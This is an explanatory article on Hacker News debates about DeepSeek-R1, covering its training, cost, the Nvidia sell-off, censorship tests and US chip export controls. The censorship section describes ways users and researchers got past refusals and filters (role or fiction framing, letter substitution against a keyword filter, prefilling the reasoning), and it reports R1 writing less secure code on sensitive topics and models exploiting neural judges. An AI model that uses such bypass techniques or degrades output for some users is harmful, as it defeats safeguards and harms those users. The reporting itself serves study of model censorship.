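# How Hacker News reacted to DeepSeek-R1 and the US–China AI race

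## The release of R1, its training cost and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek trained it as a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The company also published the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so anyone can download, run and modify it. R1 scored about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI, and news reports put R1's cost below $6 million. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, fell about 17%. By 29 January readers were sharing *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, defended US limits on chip sales to China.

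Programmers argued about all of it on Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Users submit links, and the front page ranks them by votes and age. Users also vote on comments, so those that please early readers rise to the top of the thread and collect many of the replies. Moderators also intervene. In the thread on Amodei's essay, one asked users to avoid "nationalistic flamewar" tangents, which presumably kept some of the angrier remarks off the page. Links can also appear under a different title, as when Jeffrey Emanuel's essay on the chip maker, "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock", ran as *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*. Willison (2025) used the Hacker News title for his own blog post about the essay, but thought that even this title undersold it.

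Hacker News threads are useful for finding arguments but are a poor measure of how many people believe them. Commenters select themselves, one person can post twenty times, and an upvote may mean agreement, amusement or thanks for a link. Threads also drift off topic. After Nvidia's shares fell, for example, a complaint that programmers know nothing about share prices led to a long dispute over whether surgeons are worse.

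### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model from December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). In this design, called a mixture of experts, the network contains many small sub-networks, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the others.

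*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the second stage. DeepSeek began with a trial version, R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone. In this method, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score gave equal weight to correct results and correct format. A program can check results by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against test cases. Correct format meant that the model put its reasoning between designated markers. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked solutions at this stage. It also avoided using a second neural network as judge, because its researchers had seen models learn to exploit such judges.

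For each question the model writes 16 answers. If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

and training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and 4 are correct, with one point for correctness. Then each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, teaches it nothing, since every score equals the mean. The older standard method estimates the expected score with a second network of about the same size as the model. Using the group's own average saves that memory and computation.

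On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. The answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To fix this, DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with a bonus for staying in one language. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples and ran another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1. It trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and on a test of editing code in several languages (53.3% to 61.7%). DeepSeek used OpenAI's reported scores for o1 because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

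DeepSeek released six smaller distilled models alongside R1, and these caused a lot of confusion. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek took Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama models from the American company Meta, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on the same 800,000 samples, without reinforcement learning. People who said they were running R1 on a laptop were nearly always running one of these. At one byte per parameter, R1 itself needs about 671 gigabytes of memory, more than the combined 640 gigabytes of eight 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

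### The release thread

The Hacker News thread *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) opened on the day of the release, and many of the comments are delighted. The user ozgune noted that DeepSeek had announced the model, the recipe and the distilled models together. Another user, jerpint, quoted the terms of the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and modification, and DeepSeek's added statement that users may distil R1 to train other models. jerpint took this as an attempt to undercut companies that keep their models closed. Willison, posting as simonw, ran an 8.54-gigabyte distilled Llama and asked it for a joke about a pelican and a walrus who run a tea room. He called the joke "rubbish" but found the visible chain of thought "fascinating".

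Some of the enthusiasm was about benchmark results. One user noticed that the distilled model with 8 billion parameters beat Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet on most of the listed tests. Another, noodletheworld, promised to eat a hat if that model turned out more than slightly better than others of its size, and a third thought the result showed more about benchmarks than about R1. The doubters had a good case. Guo and colleagues report that about three quarters of the 800,000 training samples were mathematics or code, and they tested the distilled models on mathematics, code and science. Such training should produce high scores on those tests, so the scores are weak evidence of other abilities. The user tkgally ran a more useful test of the full model, with long Japanese texts and word puzzles, and found it much better than DeepSeek's previous reasoning mode but somewhat worse than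 o1.

One user marvelled that a small company, backed by a hedge fund of about 160 employees, could compete with OpenAI's "infinite budget". wrasee called the comparison unfair, arguing that the big laboratories do the original research and that models like DeepSeek's "always appear 6 to 12 months later". Others objected that DeepSeek had contributed real inventions and that following quickly is hard. matthewdgreen asked how the big companies would recoup their spending "when all they're buying is a 6-12 month head start".

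wrasee's estimate was about right for V3, which Amodei placed close to American models 7 to 10 months older. For reasoning models it was too long. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so the lead that it had bought lasted about four months. matthewdgreen's question gets harder as the lead gets shorter, and it doesn't depend on who invented what. It is also, more or less, the question that investors put to Nvidia's customers a week later.

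### What the $5.576 million paid for

The training cost that was widely quoted by then comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which appeared a month before R1 and concerns the earlier model. The report multiplies hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chip is the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with reduced chip-to-chip bandwidth to comply with American export rules of 2022. A revision of those rules barred the H800 from China in 2023. DeepSeek published no such figure for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* printed a revised version of the R1 paper.

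| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
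| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

The R1 rows match the other details in the paper: 512 chips running for 198 hours make 101,376 chip-hours, and running for 80 hours they make 40,960. Some headlines in September gave $294,000 as the cost of the whole model, the reverse of January's confusion. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that this amount is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on V3. Together the two runs cost $5.87 million.

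Is the V3 figure believable? A rough check is possible. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek reports 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations.}$$

That works out to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip over 2.664 million chip-hours, roughly a third of what an H800 can do at 16-bit precision and a sixth of what it can do at 8-bit. Well-run clusters reach such rates. A comparison in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also suggests that the chip-hour count is plausible. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality, took 30.84 million hours on the better H100, about 11 times as many. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is also about 11 times the 37 billion that DeepSeek's model uses. Nearly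 the whole gap in chip-hours therefore matches a design choice that anyone can check in the published weights. Outsiders can't check the number of training tokens, as Amodei pointed out while taking the figure at face value.

So the reported cost is probably accurate, but it covers only the final training run. The V3 report excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (in an ablation, researchers remove one component to see what it contributed). The figure also leaves out wages and failed earlier attempts, and it counts two months' rent for the chips instead of the price of buying them. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips worth about $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would cost about $41 million, seven times the reported training cost. DeepSeek also improved V3's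 reasoning by distilling from an early model of the R1 series. The 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training can hardly include the training of that model, since R1-Zero alone took twenty times as many.

DeepSeek stated most of this openly, and the confusion arose when others repeated it. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap as Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, compared the "under $6 million" with an estimate for developing o1 and put R1's cost at 3% to 5% of o1's. The AI blogger Zvi, in *DeepSeek*, objected that this kind of comparison treats the computing cost of V3 as the whole cost of creating R1, though he thought Americans had mostly misled themselves. One Hacker News commenter went further and reasoned that a 99% discount made the newly announced $500 billion Stargate data-centre project worth $5 billion. Others replied that Stargate is a plan for buildings and chips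 that will serve users for years, and that R1's training run should be compared with o1's.

The best available figure for an American model came from Amodei, who wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. A commenter in the thread on his essay calculated that DeepSeek's reported cost was still 3 to 10 times lower. That is about right if "a few" means two to five, since $20 million is 3.6 times $5.576 million and $50 million is 9 times. Amodei did not dispute that DeepSeek had trained its model for much less, but he argued that the saving was in line with the existing trend. If the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, and V3 was about a factor of two behind the American models of a year before, V3 should cost about one-eighth as much to train as those models did.

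Amodei's argument depends on the fourfold annual rate, which he offered as a guess. His own team's published estimate from 2020 was 1.68 times a year, for better algorithms alone. At that rate, the expected saving falls to about 3.4 times, and DeepSeek did better than expected across most of the commenter's range. Amodei also runs a competitor. Still, he was right that a factor of 3 to 10 is far smaller than the factor of 100 that was frightening people.

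### The sell-off of 27 January

On Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The fall cut the company's market value by $589 billion, from about $3.5 trillion to about $2.9 trillion. A Hacker News thread titled "Nvidia's $589B DeepSeek rout" had 574 comments by the time someone linked to it from *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*.

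Nvidia's shares fell a month after DeepSeek had published V3 and its training cost, a strange delay if markets react quickly. Amodei considered V3 the real innovation, rather than R1. A commenter similarly argued that V2, the model before V3, already contained most of the cost savings.

The falls in other companies' shares suggest that investors expected the world to need fewer data centres. By McKenna's mid-afternoon figures, Broadcom had lost over 19% and the chip manufacturer TSMC more than 15%, while two power companies, Constellation and Vistra, had lost 20% and more than 25% respectively. If investors had mainly feared that someone else would take Nvidia's business, Broadcom and TSMC should have fallen less, because Broadcom helps Google design its alternative to Nvidia's chips and TSMC makes chips for nearly all of Nvidia's rivals. The power companies' shares should hardly have moved.

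Many commenters thought that bet was backwards, and the name they kept invoking was Jevons. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, because cheaper power found more uses. One commenter did the useful work of stating when this holds. Let $e$ be the amount of AI that one chip delivers and $Q$ the amount that people buy, so that the number of chips needed is $Q/e$. If the price falls in proportion to $1/e$ and purchases grow as $e^{\varepsilon}$, then

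$$\text{chips needed} \propto e^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

which rises only if $\varepsilon$, the elasticity of demand, is greater than 1. In the commenter's example the cost of AI falls by 90% and people buy five times as much; the world then needs half as many chips as before. Jevons's paradox is thus a possibility whose truth depends on a number, and in January 2025 nobody had measured the number. Amodei had a reason to expect a high one, at least for training. Developers value a smarter model so much, he wrote, that they put every saving into a bigger training run. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

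Nvidia's fiscal year ended on 26 January 2025, the day before its shares fell, so its annual accounts separate sales before the fall from sales after it. Its revenue was $130.5 billion in that fiscal year and about $216 billion in the next. In October 2025 it became the first company with a market value above $5 trillion. These results don't isolate DeepSeek's effect, since many other things raised demand over the same months. They do refute the forecast, common in January, that companies would stop ordering chips while their engineers got more out of the ones they had.

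A more careful bearish argument raised matthewdgreen's question again, this time about Nvidia. Nvidia's sales depended on a few very large buyers, who hoped their spending would give them a moat (something that keeps competitors from copying a company's product and taking its profits). If a small Chinese company could match o1 within months, there was no moat, and investors would eventually refuse to pay for the next round of chips.

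The argument has so far failed as a forecast about spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent hundreds of billions of dollars on capital projects in 2025, and they planned to spend considerably more in 2026. But this spending doesn't show whether a short lead over imitators can ever pay for itself, which was the other part of the argument. Most of the four companies' profits come from advertising, shopping, software and cloud services, so they can buy chips for years without showing that AI models alone earn the money back.

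Other commenters questioned Nvidia's competitive advantage. The company was keeping about 55% of its revenue as profit, which gave every customer a reason to look for another supplier. One commenter argued that Nvidia is overpriced unless AI is worth trillions, in which case somebody will spend whatever it takes to build a rival. The replies focused on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and on how hard it is to change the habits of a large community of developers by spending money. One user recalled from experience that Microsoft had paid companies to write apps for its Windows Phone, which failed anyway. Emanuel's essay, as Willison summarises it, lists four defences for Nvidia: CUDA, good Linux drivers, fast connections between chips, and profits that it can reinvest.

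DeepSeek's work did not clearly support either side. Its engineers had written low-level code to get around the H800's slow connections. Some people took this as proof that CUDA was dispensable, but the code ran only on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's net margin was 56% in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Competitors may still reduce that margin, but they had not begun to in the first nine months after R1's release.

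Commenters also distinguished between training a model and running it, which developers call inference. One optimist supposed that both had become 40 times more efficient, and a reply asked whether only training had. A company trains a model once but may then run it for a hundred million people every day. Someone else answered that V3 also compresses the data a model must keep in memory while it generates text, which makes each token cheaper to produce. Both replies are correct, because each token is cheaper but a reasoning model generates many more of them. In the data that Guo and colleagues used for fine-tuning, mathematics samples averaged 6,094 tokens and general ones 1,420. Nvidia also pointed to the demands of inference on the day its shares fell. Its statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Dismisses China AI Threat, Says DeepSeek Still Needs Its Chips*, praised DeepSeek's work and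 added that inference "requires significant numbers of NVIDIA GPUs".

At least one commenter disputed this conclusion. They mistook a distilled model that ran perfectly well on an old MacBook for the full R1, and argued that demand would therefore soon move away from data centres altogether.

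## Censorship in R1 and how commenters tested it

In June 1989, Chinese troops killed hundreds of pro-democracy protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. The Chinese government suppresses discussion of the killings, so asking about them is a quick way to test whether a Chinese chatbot follows the government's line. Hacker News users repeatedly asked DeepSeek's models about the killings in January 2025, and disagreed about whether the models answered.

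### The Promptfoo test

Much of the argument took place in a thread about a test by Promptfoo, a company that makes software for finding faults in language models. Its chief executive, Ian Webster, describes the test in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*. He started with questions on subjects such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and President Xi Jinping, and generated others automatically until he had 1,360 prompts, about 20 per subject. He sent them to R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to the companies that host models.

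R1's stock answers on Chinese politics lack its usual reasoning, so Webster counted every response without reasoning as a refusal. About 85% of the responses lacked it, which gives the 1,156 in the title. For example, when he asked how to get pro-independence messages past media restrictions in Taipei, R1 produced a statement that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times" and that separatism was bound to fail.

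Simple rewordings got past the refusals. Webster could get an answer by setting the question in North Korea or an imaginary dictatorship, asking for general historical background, or asking for the answer as part of a novel. He guessed that DeepSeek had done the bare minimum to satisfy the authorities. One commenter hoped the censorship was deliberately crude, as an insult to the censors.

Others criticised the test itself. One complained that it had no control group, and another noticed that some prompts asked for disinformation or for ways to spy on diplomatic talks, which an American company might also want its model to refuse. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) showed that they were right. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of a 1,156-prompt version of the set, so Webster's 85% is a poor measure of political censorship. The patriotic statements are better evidence,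 since an ordinary safety refusal doesn't include a defence of the One-China principle. R1 was also less consistent than a single run suggests. Ars Technica got detailed answers to some of the prompts that Promptfoo had recorded as refused (*The questions the Chinese government doesn't want DeepSeek AI to answer*).

### Why users got contradictory answers

Some commenters who ran R1 at home insisted that it answered freely, while others got refusals. Differences in what each person was running explain most of the disagreement. DeepSeek's website had a filter outside the model, the full R1 had refusals trained into its weights, and the distilled models were different models. The first row below comes from Fortune (2025), and Hacker News users posted the rest.

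| What was running | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| R1 on DeepSeek's website or app | The square's historical significance | Began to describe the massacre, then deleted the text and apologised |
| V3 on an American host | What happened at Tiananmen Square? | Answered |
| Full R1 on the same host | The same | Censored |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion parameters | Tell me about the massacre | Described the army's use of tanks and troops, and the many casualties |
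| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | What happened in 1989? | Refused |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | The same | Listed the protests and the crackdown |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | What was the massacre? | Refused, then answered when asked to write as an Oxford student |

The website's filter seems to have looked for keywords. One user described a relative's session in which typing "Tiananmen" brought an immediate apology. When the relative misspelt the word or asked about the year before 1990, the answer continued until the word itself appeared, then vanished. The user thought the model was running locally, but several replies explained that it couldn't have been. Another user got an account of the man who blocked the tanks by asking DeepSeek to replace A with 4 and E with 3. The filter also covered topics unrelated to China. Someone who asked about the death of the Russian dissident Alexei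 Navalny got the same apology.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues measured this kind of filter on DeepSeek's site and four other Chinese chat services in March 2025 (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They wrote each of 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, asked each version five times, and recorded the traffic between server and browser. DeepSeek's site, which was running V3 for this test, blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. It blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" every time in both forms of Chinese, before the model had generated a word.

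Deletion in mid-answer was far less regular because it depends on what the model writes. Across the five services, 349 questions had an answer deleted this way at least once, but only 29 had it deleted in all five runs, so two people could ask the same question on the same website and truthfully report opposite results. "Who is the leader of China?" was one of DeepSeek's more reliable triggers because the answer contains Xi Jinping's name.

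The filter isn't part of the R1 download, so running the model on another company's server is a better way to test the weights themselves. The user who compared V3 with R1 on one American host, Fireworks, reasoned that Fireworks was unlikely to censor only one of them. A second user compressed the full R1 to roughly two bits per parameter and ran it on a rented server with 256 gigabytes of memory. When asked "What is the status of Taiwan?", the model reliably gave a stock answer with no reasoning, but the single word "Taiwan" produced a milder response.

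The distilled models hardly ever refused. Naseh and colleagues gave all six of them 10,030 questions that the full R1 censors, and the models censored between 0.15% and 0.30%. But most of those cases concerned Tiananmen, so commenters were testing the distilled models on the subject they were most likely to refuse. A small change in wording could also change whether a model refused. This may explain why one user reported that small local models refused questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in western China, 80% of the time.

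These leftover refusals probably came partly from R1's own refusals slipping into the fine-tuning data, as Naseh and colleagues also suspect. The 32-billion-parameter model used the same sentence as R1: "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." The base model may also have contributed. One user found that a Qwen coding model with no training from DeepSeek would discuss the Kent State shootings, in which American soldiers killed four students in 1970, but not Tiananmen.

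### How much the full R1 censors

To avoid Promptfoo's problem, Naseh and colleagues took their subjects from an archive of articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet. They collected questions on these subjects from Twitter, Reddit and GPT-4o, and dropped any that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama 3 flagged as unsafe. The resulting set of 10,030 questions includes only those that R1 censored, so it can't be used to calculate a refusal rate. In a separate test that can, GPT-4.1 wrote 30 questions on each of 96 subjects, and R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects. It censored two-thirds of the questions even on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign.

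About 97% of the censored answers in the main set were patriotic statements, and 3% were plain refusals. One commenter had advised people to translate taboo questions into Chinese, but R1 censored 99.6% of the set in Chinese, against 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Yet it summarised and translated the deleted articles with no sign of censorship. DeepSeek had apparently trained R1 to censor its answers to direct questions, but it still had the knowledge to answer them.

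DeepSeek probably added much of this censorship late in training. V3 censored only 13% of the 10,030 questions. The distilled models, which censored almost none, shared R1's fine-tuning data but not its last round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmlessness. A commenter suggested in January that the distilled models had inherited the reasoning without the safety training. It wouldn't have taken much censored data to pass the censorship on. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples, and a Qwen model trained on the mixture censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan.

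Removing the censorship is also fairly easy. R1 skips its reasoning when it censors, so Naseh and colleagues started the reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", and repeated them if necessary. R1 then answered about 98% of the questions it had censored.

Perplexity, an American AI search company, took the more expensive route of retraining R1. It released the result, R1 1776, in February 2025 after further training on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored subjects. Webster had predicted an uncensored equivalent within "a week or so", and it took about three weeks. R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 questions, but it may have become less accurate. Naseh and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to compare its answers to 600 of the questions with those the original R1 gave after their trick. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%. That margin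 deserves some caution, because the judges are language models and the researchers were testing their own method against a rival. R1 1776 did make one error that anyone can check, wrongly describing the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests.

Refusals may be easier to remove than a slant in the answers. In *Guided Intelligence*, Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Communist Party's "information guidance", its policy of steering public opinion.

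### The comparison with American models

Many commenters argued that American models censor too. One in the Promptfoo thread wrote, "Censorship for thee. 'Alignment' for me." They reported that ChatGPT wouldn't write an erotic story about a chief executive and a secretary, and that Llama 3.1 refused about half the time when asked to summarise Fox News transcripts. Llama 3.2 declined to list crimes committed by Jewish people, but when a user changed "Jewish" to "Christian", it produced a list that began with the Crusades.

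These cases show that American companies restrict their models, sometimes unevenly, but not that the restrictions protect the American state. Commenters who disagreed had better examples on that point. ChatGPT would discuss the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians, and would help compile a list of awful things the US government has done. DeepSeek refused to name the ten worst massacres by the Chinese government but answered the same question about the US government.

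A critic objected that the US government talks openly about My Lai, so a fair test needs a subject it would rather keep quiet. The critic told ChatGPT several times that they were being tracked by the US government and needed to escape. ChatGPT sometimes refused to help and sometimes raised the possibility of mental illness. It did neither when the prompt named the Chinese government instead. This was the most interesting experiment in the thread, but the critic tried it only a few times, and ChatGPT's answers vary. Another commenter used softer wording about the US government, and ChatGPT recommended a VPN and a lawyer.

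The argument about who orders the censorship doesn't depend on how many questions each model refuses. OpenAI decides what ChatGPT won't say, and a competitor can decide otherwise. One commenter ranked Claude as much more restrictive than ChatGPT, and DeepSeek as the least restrictive. Chinese companies can't make that choice about politics. The rules for generative AI require them to "uphold the core socialist values", and as Ablove and colleagues note, the authorities reportedly ordered two services to close in July 2023 for failing to meet legal requirements. One user replied that censorship by companies and rich individuals was at least as frightening. That may be true, but users can switch companies, and one company's rules don't bind the others.

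Chinese censorship can also affect American models without anyone ordering it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers closer to Beijing's line when researchers questioned them in Chinese than in English. A commenter had guessed in January 2025 that something like this would happen, reasoning that some languages have more uncensored training text than others.

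Many programmers thought censorship was irrelevant to them because they wanted working code, and one was willing to bet that it didn't affect 99.99% of DeepSeek's use. Others answered that they now asked chatbots what they used to ask Google. A few worried that a model might write worse code for some customers, and there is now some evidence for this. An overview by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, includes a study by the security company CrowdStrike, in which R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. The rate rose when prompts mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. This might be sabotage, but political training can evidently also affect other tasks by accident. When Naseh and colleagues trained their Qwen model to censor Taiwan, it also began to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

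### Newer DeepSeek models

DeepSeek has kept the censorship in later models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The commerce secretary, whose department runs CAISI, used the release to announce that "American AI dominates", so the department had an obvious interest in the result.

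TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in only 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for the American models. These figures are much lower than the refusal rates in *R1dacted* because they measure agreement with the party line. In November 2025, CAISI used a larger set of questions to test a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, with about 26% agreement in Chinese, so DeepSeek's update had made R1 more censored.

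Academic research also found censorship in DeepSeek's answers. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 political questions they had compiled in June 2023, repeating the experiment more than 100 times. According to *Inside the Black Box* (2026), 22% of DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate, while no American model exceeded 10%, and the censorship persisted in English.

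In July 2026, Albergotti reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that one of DeepSeek's open models had told researchers there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it replied that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

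## Chip export controls and the charge that DeepSeek copied American models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and R1 seemed to show that the restrictions had failed. Amodei argued in an essay on 29 January 2025 that the restrictions now mattered more than before. He runs Anthropic, one of DeepSeek's competitors, and some Hacker News commenters thought this explained his conclusion.

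### Amodei's case for the controls

Amodei argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the number of chips needed for the best models, because developers spend any savings on stronger ones. He expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have those chips. If China got them too, he feared that it would put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time, and their lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

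He gave two reasons why R1 didn't count against this. First, reasoning training was new, so spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, and several companies could reach o1's level until the leaders were spending hundreds of millions. Second, he argued, smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade, roughly the reported cost of DeepSeek's chips at $20,000 each, but would struggle to hide the tens of billions that millions of chips would cost.

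The weakest step in Amodei's argument is from a temporary lead to a lasting one, which he offers only as a possibility. He also doesn't mention that a country that can't train the best model might steal its weights. It would still need a great many chips to run the model for millions of users.

### The objections on Hacker News

The stored copy of the thread on the essay had 150 points and 184 comments. Some commenters argued that the controls had backfired because a chip shortage had pushed DeepSeek towards memory-saving methods. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published on the same day as the essay, similarly argued that engineers who can't buy more computing power learn to use what they have.

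A defender of Amodei replied that a lab short of chips naturally optimises harder than one with ample capital. Both sides agree on this, but they dispute whether the lab ends up better off. A lab's effective computing power is roughly the number of chips it has multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. If scarcity makes a lab twice as efficient but leaves it with a fifth of the chips, it has two-fifths of the effective computing power it would have had without the controls. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American labs could apply them to much larger clusters.

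Other commenters predicted that China would build its own chips, a better objection because it concerns the longer term. Amodei thought that Huawei's Ascend chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more hopeful. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, he told President Xi in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS supports the controls but concludes that they can at best slow this effort.

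Commenters also complained that Amodei profits from the policy he recommends. He does stand to gain, because controls handicap his Chinese rivals and chips that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to American buyers. But nearly everyone with expertise in this dispute has a stake in it. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Brookings discloses donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Commenters who defended Amodei said he was worried about military advantage, and his essay supports this. He wrote that China should share in AI's benefits for science and medicine, and that the aim was to deny it military dominance. But chip controls can't block only military uses, since the same chips can train a model for either purpose.

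### Why both sides claim the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, and the history of that chip is the main reason R1 didn't settle the argument. As CSIS explains, the October 2022 rules covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Officials assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the limits. They didn't know that Nvidia builds its chips with fuses, which it can blow after manufacture to switch off faulty parts. Nvidia blew fuses on its A100 to slow the links, left the processing power alone, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, based on the newer H100, needed only minor re-engineering.

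Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't change the rules until October 2023. Over roughly that year, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, although this includes chips that few people use for AI. The legal chips were so good that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling.

Opponents of the controls can argue that DeepSeek matched o1 on a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with them, and that the chip's slow links prompted some of DeepSeek's best engineering. Supporters have the better argument, which is that DeepSeek probably got its H800s before they were banned, so R1 shows what a badly drafted rule lets through. The H800 kept its processing power, so R1 doesn't show whether a lab could manage without advanced chips, and a ban doesn't remove chips already in Chinese data centres. The commenters' point about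 memory is also weaker than it looks, because the 2022 rules limited the links and not the memory. Still, the episode should worry anyone whose plan, like Amodei's, depends on governments closing loopholes quickly.

It is less clear which other chips DeepSeek had. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm that relied on anonymous sources, estimated that the 50,000 consisted of 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. Amodei inferred that DeepSeek had probably smuggled the H100s. He also argued that the controls were working, because otherwise all of DeepSeek's chips would have been H100s. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the rules.

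### How the rules changed in 2025 and 2026

Amodei wanted tighter controls, including a ban on the H20. Washington spent much of the next two years loosening them.

| Nvidia chip | What it is | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Standard versions | Illegal since the October 2022 rules |
| A800, H800 | The same with slower links | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Weaker at training, good at inference | Legal, then blocked, then allowed again in 2025 |
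| H200 | Stronger successor to the H100 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| Blackwell | The generation after Hopper | Illegal |

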